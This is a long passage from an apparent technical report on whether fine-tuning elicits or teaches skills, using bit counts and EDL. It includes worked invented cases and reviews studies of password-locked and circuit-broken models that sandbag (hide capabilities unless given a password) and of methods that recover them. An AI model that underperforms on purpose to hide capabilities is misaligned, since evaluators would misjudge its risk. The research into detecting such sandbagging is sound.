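For the invented rule, the wrong table that is hardest to detect differs from the correct one only by having two entries swapped. Its trace for a random 20-digit number matches the correct trace only if neither entry is used, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. This makes I about 4.5. With 3,628,800 tables and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives (15.1 + 3.0) / 4.5, or just over four, so five traces are enough. This estimate is conservative, because two traces are nearly always enough.

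The advantage of traces varies greatly between rules. One simulation in *CoT Information* used finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. For strings of 10 symbols, one trace of the states was worth about 600 answers. In another simulation, the rule repeatedly compared a weighted sum of the last eight bits with a threshold, and a trace was worth only about six answers. The invented rule is closer to the second case, with two traces worth about eight answers.

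All these results assume that the same question always produces the same trace, but a language model samples its traces at random. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study the random case in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*. They found no single ratio between the numbers of traces and answers needed for the same accuracy that holds for every family of rules. In one natural family, the probability of the next bit depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. For traces of d² steps in this family, the number of traces needed grows roughly in proportion to d, and the number of answers roughly in proportion to d². With d = 100, that would mean roughly 100 times as many answers as traces, ignoring constants and logarithms.

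The difference in computation matters more to an evaluator. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a learner can use the traces efficiently but that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient method can learn every rule in this family from answers alone. So a set of answers may contain enough bits to identify a procedure that no practical training run could find from them. Traces that contain no more information about the procedure could still make it easy to learn.

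Traces can also do harm. Altabaa and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that if a learner can produce the right answers but not the traces, fitting the traces may give it no useful guidance, and it would do better to ignore them. This might help explain why 29 reasoning traces made some small models worse in the study discussed earlier.

### Experiments that teach procedures

In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model can learn a procedure that is fully present in its training data. They generated 1,000 named Python functions by randomly combining loops, conditions and arithmetic. Each test question gave only a function's name and an input. Before training, every model scored zero because it had no way to know what the function did.

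Training on a function's source code alone left models with little or no ability to run it, even though the code contains the entire procedure. Results improved when the models first trained on 100 other functions, with both the code and 30 worked examples for each. After this stage, Qwen3-14B trained on the code alone for 100 new functions and averaged 37% accuracy on them.

After the same preparation, training on one function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 traces of that function. Without that preparation, the same few hundred bits of code were nearly useless to the model. The preparatory stage taught the model how to turn code in its training data into something it could carry out, but taught it nothing about the new functions themselves.

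They also found that varying the wording of the prompts around the code was essential, and that even then models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. So an evaluator who sees a model follow a procedure in its prompt can't assume that fine-tuning on the same text would work.

Another of their experiments shows that demonstrations can sometimes teach only a special case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented ciphers, with demonstrations that used some alphabet shifts much more often than others. The model did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts, and combining the code with the skewed demonstrations worked best.

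There is also evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can teach a capable model a procedure in an abstract form that it can transfer. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes models that learned invented algorithms for manipulating a number's digits from very little data, all of it in Python. The capable models could then write each algorithm in more than one of nine other programming languages. A control model learned the same algorithms in Python but didn't use them in the other languages it knew.

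These two studies taught procedures mainly through code. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) instead trained a model on an arithmetic function broken down into steps. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, they report that this significantly improved the model's ability to carry out the function and to generalise.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, got mixed results with 87 to 98 traces for each of four compression algorithms. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on natural-language versions of the traces and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts was right:

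| Algorithm | Encoding before | Encoding after |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6% | 80.0% |
| Lempel–Ziv–Welch | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Arithmetic encoding | 27.6% | 78.6% |
| Huffman coding | 0% | 0% |

The prompt included the algorithm's code, so these figures measure how well the model could carry out a given procedure, not whether it could have worked out the procedure from traces. The traces also came from the benchmark's own pool of 250 inputs, so the training and test problems were very similar.

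Maveli and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to the surface form of the traces and didn't learn the algorithms well enough to run them in reverse. Their results fit this explanation poorly. When the prompt contained only the decoder, which the model had to invert, it encoded about as well as or better than when the prompt contained the encoder. Its scores with only the decoder were 86.0%, 87.5% and 84.6% on the first three algorithms.

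Truncated training examples may be a simpler explanation for the complete failure on Huffman encoding. The written traces could be up to 8,192 tokens long, but training used only the first 2,048 tokens of each example. Huffman encoding has several stages, so the model may never have trained on the later ones. An evaluator who counted the bits in the full traces would have overestimated how many bits the model received.

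### Information that training fails to extract

A model can remember an example after seeing it once without learning the procedure behind it. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second and third passes, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2, and stayed fairly flat during the rest of each. They concluded that the model was recognising questions it had seen only once or twice.

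In some runs, the loss on new questions rose at the same time, because the model had become overconfident. Its accuracy on new questions still improved in the run where accuracy was reported, so memorising didn't prevent all learning. But the sharp fall in training loss came mostly from memorising particular questions, so anyone looking only at that loss would have greatly overestimated how much the model had learned about science.

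Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, compared two kinds of information in fine-tuning data. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, which they estimate requires about 5 bits. A second model matched 96.3% of the responses to the correct tone. They then trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events that happened after its pre-training. Training continued until the loss stopped improving, but the model answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

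Part of the difference is the amount of information, since the articles contained hundreds of facts. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. But even with the same amount of information, models learned facts much better from questions and answers than from articles. Numbers were also harder to learn than categories.

Facts that appeared only as steps in a chain of reasoning were especially hard for the models to recall when asked directly. Each table entry in a trace of the invented rule is such a step, so a model might learn to use the table in its working and still be unable to answer "What does 4 become?" Models that could state a new fact also often failed to use it in reasoning. An evaluator should therefore test a procedure by giving the model problems to solve, since its ability to describe the procedure is weak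 evidence of whether it can carry it out.

These results show that a model can fit a dataset well and still be unable to use much of the information in it. They don't rule out teaching a procedure with traces, because ten table entries are far fewer than 4,000 facts, and a trace repeats many of those entries in the form the model will need.

Copying the surface of a trace is easier to detect with the invented rule than with most real skills. Each line combines a running digit with the next digit of the number, so there are 100 possible pairs, and two 20-digit traces include only about a third of them. On a new problem, most steps would therefore be unfamiliar to a model that had memorised lines, while a model that had learned the table could handle every step.

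### A test for a particular model

An evaluator can test whether a few dense demonstrations are enough to teach a procedure to the model in question:

1. Draw a table for the invented rule at random after the model's pre-training has ended. The model can't have seen it, and its accuracy should start at about 10%, the rate for guessing one digit.
2. Put the table and the instructions in the prompt and check that the model can follow them. If it can't, it lacks some of the skills that the rule requires.
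3. Fine-tune separate copies of the model on the four training sets below, with no table in the prompt. Try several learning rates and numbers of passes for each.
4. Test every copy on new numbers with 20, 40 and 80 digits, and give it room to write out its working.
5. Repeat with several tables, because the model may guess some entries by luck.

| Training set | Examples | Approximate bits | What it tests |
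|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 2 | 400 | Whether two dense examples are enough |
| Bare answers, equal count | 2 | 7 | What two examples can do without the working |
| Bare answers, equal bits | 120 | 400 | Whether bits without the working are enough |
| Traces with a random digit in place of each table entry | 2 | at least 400 | What the layout alone teaches |

The bit counts assume half a bit per token for the traces, so the evaluator should measure the loss and adjust the number of answers to match. The 120 answers contain far more information than the 22 bits in the table. If the copy trained on them fails while the copy trained on two traces succeeds, a lack of information can't explain the failure, so the successful copy must have learned from the written steps.

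A weakness of this comparison is that a model trained on bare answers learns to reply immediately, and 20 steps may be too many to do without writing them out. The evaluator can repeat the test after training every copy on traces from other random tables. All the copies would then have learned the layout and the form of the rule, and would lack only the new table. This resembles the preparatory stage in the experiment by Cook and colleagues. If two traces are enough only after this preparation, the model can learn a new table from them but not the whole procedure.

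Testing on longer numbers helps show whether the model learned a procedure or something that works only on problems like those in training. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a case in which the two could look like the same skill on short inputs. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a model trained on step-by-step runs of random programs has to run programs that people wrote.

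A model can learn the rule and still score lower on longer numbers. If it gets 99% of individual steps right, it will finish 82% of 20-digit problems without a mistake, 67% of 40-digit problems and 45% of 80-digit problems. The evaluator should also score each line of the working. If the accuracy per line stays the same as the numbers get longer, the model is probably applying the rule and making occasional slips.

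The final comparison uses a model that lacks the component skills, which here are adding single digits, keeping the last digit and looking up an entry in a table. TinyStories-1B might lack them, but the evaluator would have to test each skill separately. If the capable model learns the rule from two traces and TinyStories-1B doesn't, the traces may have supplied only the table and the order of the steps.

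To check whether the missing skills explain the failure, the evaluator can teach them to the story model and repeat the test. If two traces are now enough, the earlier failure wasn't due to the model's size or design. If two traces still aren't enough, the capable model must have had some other advantage.

The invented rule is much shorter than most skills an evaluator cares about, so success shows only that two traces can teach this model a procedure of about that length. The evaluator can lengthen the rule by using ten different tables in turn, which raises the information in the tables from 22 bits to 218. The evaluator can then add traces until the model learns the longer rule. The results would show roughly how many bits of new procedure the model can learn from a given number of traces.

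## Reach a verdict and check it

An evaluator who sees a skill appear after fine-tuning can combine these measurements into one procedure:

1. State the skill and the starting model. The skill is a score on a fixed test, with fixed rules on prompts, attempts and answer length. Measure the starting score with several prompts and a lenient checker, since poor formatting can make a model seem to lack a skill, as it may have in the TinyLoRA experiments.
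2. Bound the bits supplied. For demonstrations, use the prequential code length. For RL, use the rewards or the answer key, whichever is shorter, plus any text from the environment. If the patch takes fewer bits than the data, use the patch. Record the amount of computation too.
3. Measure the bits absorbed. Calculate EDL for training sets of several sizes, starting with one example, and try several learning rates. Add a random-label control if the targets are short labels.
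4. Search for a shorter route to the same score, such as a prompt, a smaller dataset or a smaller patch. Count the bits in each route and note the score it reaches.
5. Repeat the measurements on a comparison model that lacks the skill, such as one whose developer removed the subject from its pre-training data. The bits this model needs give an estimate of what the skill requires.

| Bits supplied | Shorter route | EDL per example | Verdict |
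|---|---|---|---|
| Few, with a large gain and little computation | Not needed | Any pattern | Elicited |
| Many | Found | Any pattern | Elicited, up to the score the shorter route reaches |
| Many | Not found after a thorough search | Rises before it falls | Probably taught |
| Any other combination | | | Undecided |

"Few" means few compared with what the comparison model needed. The counts are rough, so a factor of ten is a sensible margin. A fixed threshold, such as 1,000 bits, would fail for the invented rule in the previous section. Two traces of that rule contain only about 400 bits, but the secret table takes just 22, so the traces can teach all of it. An evaluator using the threshold would wrongly conclude that the model already knew the table. The comparison model's total can also be misleadingly high if its training set was longer than necessary, so the evaluator should look for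 shorter ways to teach that model too.

A shorter route, such as a prompt, has to meet the same standard, because a prompt can contain the skill it seems to bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. Counting bits makes this judgment less subjective. A dictionary of 10,000 words might hold 100,000 bits, while the request takes fewer than 100. The evaluator can also give the prompt to the comparison model. If that model's score also rises sharply, the prompt probably supplied the skill.

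Many real runs will end up undecided. EDL doesn't cover RL, so an evaluator can't directly reach the verdict "probably taught" for an RL run that supplied many bits. The evaluator could instead collect successful attempts from the RL-trained model, fine-tune the starting model on them and calculate EDL for that fine-tuning run.

### Why "probably taught" is a weak verdict

One short route to a skill is enough to show that the model nearly had it, and anyone can check the route by running it. A large bit total can result from either elicitation or teaching, so a verdict of "probably taught" has to rest on a failed search for a short route and on the pattern of EDL. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out.

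A very short route to a skill can be almost impossible to find. Suppose a model answers well only when the prompt contains a password of eight random lower-case letters. The password takes about 38 bits to specify, but someone guessing at random would need about 100 billion attempts on average, so an evaluator could try thousands of prompts and still miss it.

The EDL pattern adds only limited support, because slow learning can produce it too, even after the evaluator has tried several learning rates.

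### An invented case with 50 traces

The numbers in this case are invented. An evaluator tests whether a model can find the security flaw in a short program. The test has 400 programs, and the model finds the flaw in 20 (5%) with the best of five ordinary prompts. After one pass of SFT on 50 traces, it finds the flaw in 280 (70%).

The traces average 2,000 tokens, and the average loss over the first pass is 0.5 bits per token. That makes 1,000 bits per trace and 50,000 for all 50. Choosing the 50 problems from a public pool of 5,000 adds at most 400 bits, so the run supplied at most about 50,400 bits. The LoRA adapter has 3 million parameters and would take 48 million bits to send, so its size doesn't give a tighter limit.

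The evaluator measures the test loss and the score at several points during the run:

| Traces | First-pass total | Loss on a fresh trace | EDL | EDL per trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 bits | 1,118 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 5% |
| 10 | 11,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits | 10 bits | 7% |
| 20 | 21,900 bits | 1,050 bits | 900 bits | 45 bits | 16% |
| 30 | 32,000 bits | 960 bits | 3,200 bits | 107 bits | 41% |
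| 40 | 41,200 bits | 890 bits | 5,600 bits | 140 bits | 63% |
| 50 | 50,000 bits | 870 bits | 6,500 bits | 130 bits | 70% |

EDL per trace rises until about 40 traces and then begins to fall, which is the pattern that indicates teaching. Other learning rates give the same pattern.

The search for a shorter route fails. Thirty more prompts reach at most 8%, as does a prompt containing two of the traces. A patch of 100 trained numbers, or 1,600 bits, reaches 9%. Smaller training sets don't work either, since 20 traces give only 16% (see the table).

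The comparison model is the same size and follows instructions about equally well, but its developer removed computer-security material from its pre-training data. It starts at 4% and needs 80 traces to reach 70%. At 1,150 bits per trace, plus about 600 bits for choosing the problems, that comes to about 92,600 bits. The tested model needed just over half as many bits, well short of a tenfold difference, so the verdict is "probably taught".

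A colleague then tries this 40-token prompt on the original model:

"Follow each input through the program line by line. After every line, state what an attacker could have put in each variable. Then report the first line that uses an attacker's value without checking it."

The model solves 65% of 400 new programs, so the result isn't just luck from picking the best of many prompts.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which uses description lengths to estimate how much researchers have overfitted to a test set, gives two simple estimates for English text, 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. This prompt has 203 characters and 35 words, so it comes to about 200 bits by the first estimate and 350 by the second. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of the 50,400 bits in the training run. The comparison model scores only 7% with the same prompt, so the prompt probably doesn't contain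 the whole skill.

The verdict changes to "elicited, up to 65%". The prompt accounts for 60 of the 65 points gained, or 92%. The last five points remain undecided and may not be real, since each score has a standard error of more than two points.

The colleague's discovery doesn't change the training run's EDL, but it shows that the rising pattern must have come mostly from slow learning. Gradient descent took dozens of traces to produce a way of working that the model could already follow on request. Before the discovery, the evaluator would have reported that a misuser needed dozens of expert traces and the means to fine-tune the model, but in fact anyone who can type a prompt can get most of the skill.

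### Calibrate on models with a known answer

The evaluator can measure how often the procedure errs by running it on models for which the correct verdict is already known. For elicitation, this requires a model that certainly has a skill but doesn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden skill without using the password.

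On tasks with long answers, such as coding and competition mathematics, SFT on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written response is more informative than a single-letter answer and harder to memorise.

A rough count in bits supports this. If a coding solution has 300 tokens at one bit each, it supplies 300 bits. Three hundred labels with four options supply at most two bits each, or 600 bits in total. The labels are 300 times as many examples as the single solution, but they may supply only about twice as many bits. Both totals are far too small to teach a model to program or to answer questions on dozens of subjects, so the procedure would correctly return "elicited".

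So few bits are enough because the model already has two complete ways of answering and only needs to learn which one to use. In a simpler example from Donoway and colleagues, the question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem", and one demonstration can settle which the user wants. In the locked models, the choice often carried over between subjects, so demonstrations from one subject could restore performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

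RL also worked in many cases. In one method, the model made a single attempt at each of 640 problems, trained on 64 of the best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. Those 32,000 attempts provided at most 32,000 bits of reward. The method recovered most of the coding skill, but one demonstration containing a few hundred bits could do the same. An evaluator who saw only the RL run could easily have mistakenly concluded that it taught the model the skill.

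The failures show where the procedure needs care:

- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used.
- On code critiques, where the model has to explain what is wrong with a program, SFT on reference critiques never restored the full skill, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.
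- RL did badly when the locked model almost never succeeded. A model imitating Pythia-1B found few correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, so it had little to reinforce. A model that had learned to output random tokens made no progress.
- Examples in the prompt didn't help. Among the prompts they tried, only those containing something very close to the password did.

The locks may also be easier to undo than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to perform well on the task before or while locking them, which may have kept the good behaviour unusually easy to elicit. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards by SFT.

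### Later experiments with locked models

The main result has held up on newer models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap between each model's locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice science questions.

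They also found another short route, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its weights. They compared this activity in the locked and unlocked states, found the direction in which it differed, and set the activity along that direction to its unlocked value at five layers. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. In one model, two pairs of examples were enough to find a direction that recovered 97%. But the method needs some examples of the unlocked behaviour. A version that worked without the password recovered only about 28% in a test on a different task.

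A stronger lock defeated both methods. It used circuit-breaking to train the model to scramble its internal activity whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, since it scored within four points of its normal level when given the password. Failed fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a skill is absent, and the procedure leaves this case undecided.

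Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found that fine-tuning can fail even on ordinary password locks. They tested two locked Mistral models and averaged each fine-tuning result over five runs:

| Locked model | SFT with LoRA | SFT of all parameters | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
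| Mistral base | 39.2% | 28.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral instruct | 21.5% | 17.8% | 51.4% |

Here, the examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, the reverse of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. The difference may come from how each team trained its locks. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of lock, if any, a model has, so the search should cover both prompts and fine-tuning.

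Results also varied widely between runs when there were few demonstrations. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then tried to restore its MMLU score by SFT. With four demonstrations, the average score was 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points across five runs. With 16, the average was 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A single failed run on four demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that no short route exists.

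The scoring method can also create an apparent success. Le and colleagues applied their activity edit to a circuit-broken model that another team had released. When they scored only the model's choice of answer letter, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap. But the model's generated text was largely incoherent, and when they required coherent answers, the recovery fell to 35%.

Locked models test only whether the procedure detects elicitation. To test whether it detects teaching, the evaluator needs skills that the model certainly lacks. New random tables for the invented rule would work for short procedures, and lists of random facts would work for larger amounts of information. The evaluator could mix these cases with locked models, have a colleague apply the procedure without knowing which is which, and count the errors. The results would also show whether a tenfold margin is too strict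 or too loose.

### A rival test based on what the model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the distinction without counting bits. They ask which behaviours the starting model can already produce in practice, and call this set its accessible support. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within the set more likely, and capability creation if it expands the set. Capability creation is close to what this report means by teaching.

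They start from the way RL usually works on language models. Training rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The best possible result of this trade-off is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The quantity being minimised has the same form as free energy in physics, with reward playing the part of negative energy. Li and Liu show that SFT can fit the same form if the demonstrations determine which responses count as low-energy.

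The formula explains how a behaviour that a model could already produce, but rarely did, can suddenly become common and make the score jump. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the relative odds of the right answer by e², or about 7.4, so it is still about one-seventh as likely as the wrong one. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the right answer becomes about three times as likely as the wrong one.

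A response with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. But a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a strict test would classify nearly everything as elicitation. Li and Liu therefore ask what the model can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, search and training, and they describe four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training stabilises it. Learning a format is often like this.
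- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling can't reliably complete. Reaching it takes search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and the model needs new information or a different kind of training.

The first two are elicitation. The third is creation when training makes the behaviour reachable, and in the fourth, ordinary SFT and RL have nothing to work with. Li and Liu argue that SFT on traces from a search procedure can bring in new behaviour and that RL may only make an existing behaviour more common, so they reject the common view that SFT can only imitate while RL discovers. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion, because the verdict depends on the information and computation behind a run, not on the name of the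 training method.

### Where the two tests disagree

To apply the rival test, an evaluator would usually let the starting model attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. Either this test or the bit count can indicate that fine-tuning taught a skill when the other does not.

Counting bits correctly classifies training on the random codebook as teaching. The codebook assigns one of 1,024 symbols to each of 1,000 words, and a model that has never seen it has none of its 10,000 bits. With 10,000 guesses per word, the model has a better than 99.9% chance of hitting the right symbol for any given word, but someone still has to supply 10 bits per word to identify the correct guesses. Checking only whether one of the guesses is right would make the training look like elicitation. The same problem affects multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing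 can usually find the right answer within a few tries.

A locked model produces the opposite disagreement. Without the password, it may never give a good answer in thousands of attempts, so the skill looks unreachable, yet one demonstration may restore it. Counting bits gives the correct verdict, "elicited". Li and Liu could reach the same verdict by including a little fine-tuning in the budget, but then it would depend on how much fine-tuning they allow, which is what the bit count measures.

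Similarly, suppose that in the invented security case, before anyone found the prompt, the starting model had solved only 18% of the programs at least once in 64 attempts. Most of the skill would have seemed out of reach, even though the model later solved 65% of the programs with a 40-token prompt and a single attempt at each.

These cases differ in whether the missing information has to be supplied separately for each problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, picking out the successful attempt takes 10 bits. A skill covering 1,000 problems takes 10,000 bits if every problem needs its own 10, but it may take only 10 in total if one instruction makes the successful kind of attempt common on every problem. Repeated sampling can't distinguish the two, but finding the shortest route that works on new problems can.

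The rival test does better with skills that come from computation. AlphaZero needed only a few thousand bits from outside to learn superhuman chess, but its untrained network couldn't play well however often anyone sampled its moves. Li and Liu would call this creation. Counting bits and ignoring computation would lead to a verdict of elicitation, so the procedure gives an immediate verdict of "elicited" only if training used little computation.

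Repeated sampling also takes little compute and no training, so it is worth including in the search for a shorter route. To guard against lucky guesses, the evaluator should give the comparison model the same number of attempts and compare the results. If the starting model solves most problems within 64 attempts and the comparison model solves almost none, the skill was probably within the starting model's reach.

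### When the verdict is a matter of degree

Elicitation and teaching are the ends of a scale. *Bits That Count* describes its EDL patterns as signs of the predominant way a model is learning, so a model may be doing a mix of both. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some toy models from the start of training and others later. Both groups had the skill, but the models locked from the start were further from showing it. Donoway and colleagues could move a model along the scale by first teaching it a component of the target task.

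A skill can be partly elicited and partly taught, which a single label would hide. Suppose the 40-token prompt in the security case had reached only 35% instead of 65%. Then 30 points of the 65-point gain would have been elicited, and the other 35 would probably have been taught if no other short route turned up. Calling the whole skill "taught" would hide how much of it anyone could get with a sentence, while "elicited" would exaggerate how easy the rest was to obtain.

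In such a case, the evaluator can report the cheapest known route to each score:

| Score | Cheapest known route | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ordinary prompt | almost none |
| 35% | The 40-token prompt | about 350 |
| 63% | 40 traces | about 41,500 |
| 70% | 50 traces | about 50,400 |

The figures for the traces include the bits for choosing the problems, and every entry is an upper limit. The evaluator could next search between 350 and 41,500 bits by combining the prompt with a handful of traces, since a model that already follows the right method may need much less help with the rest.
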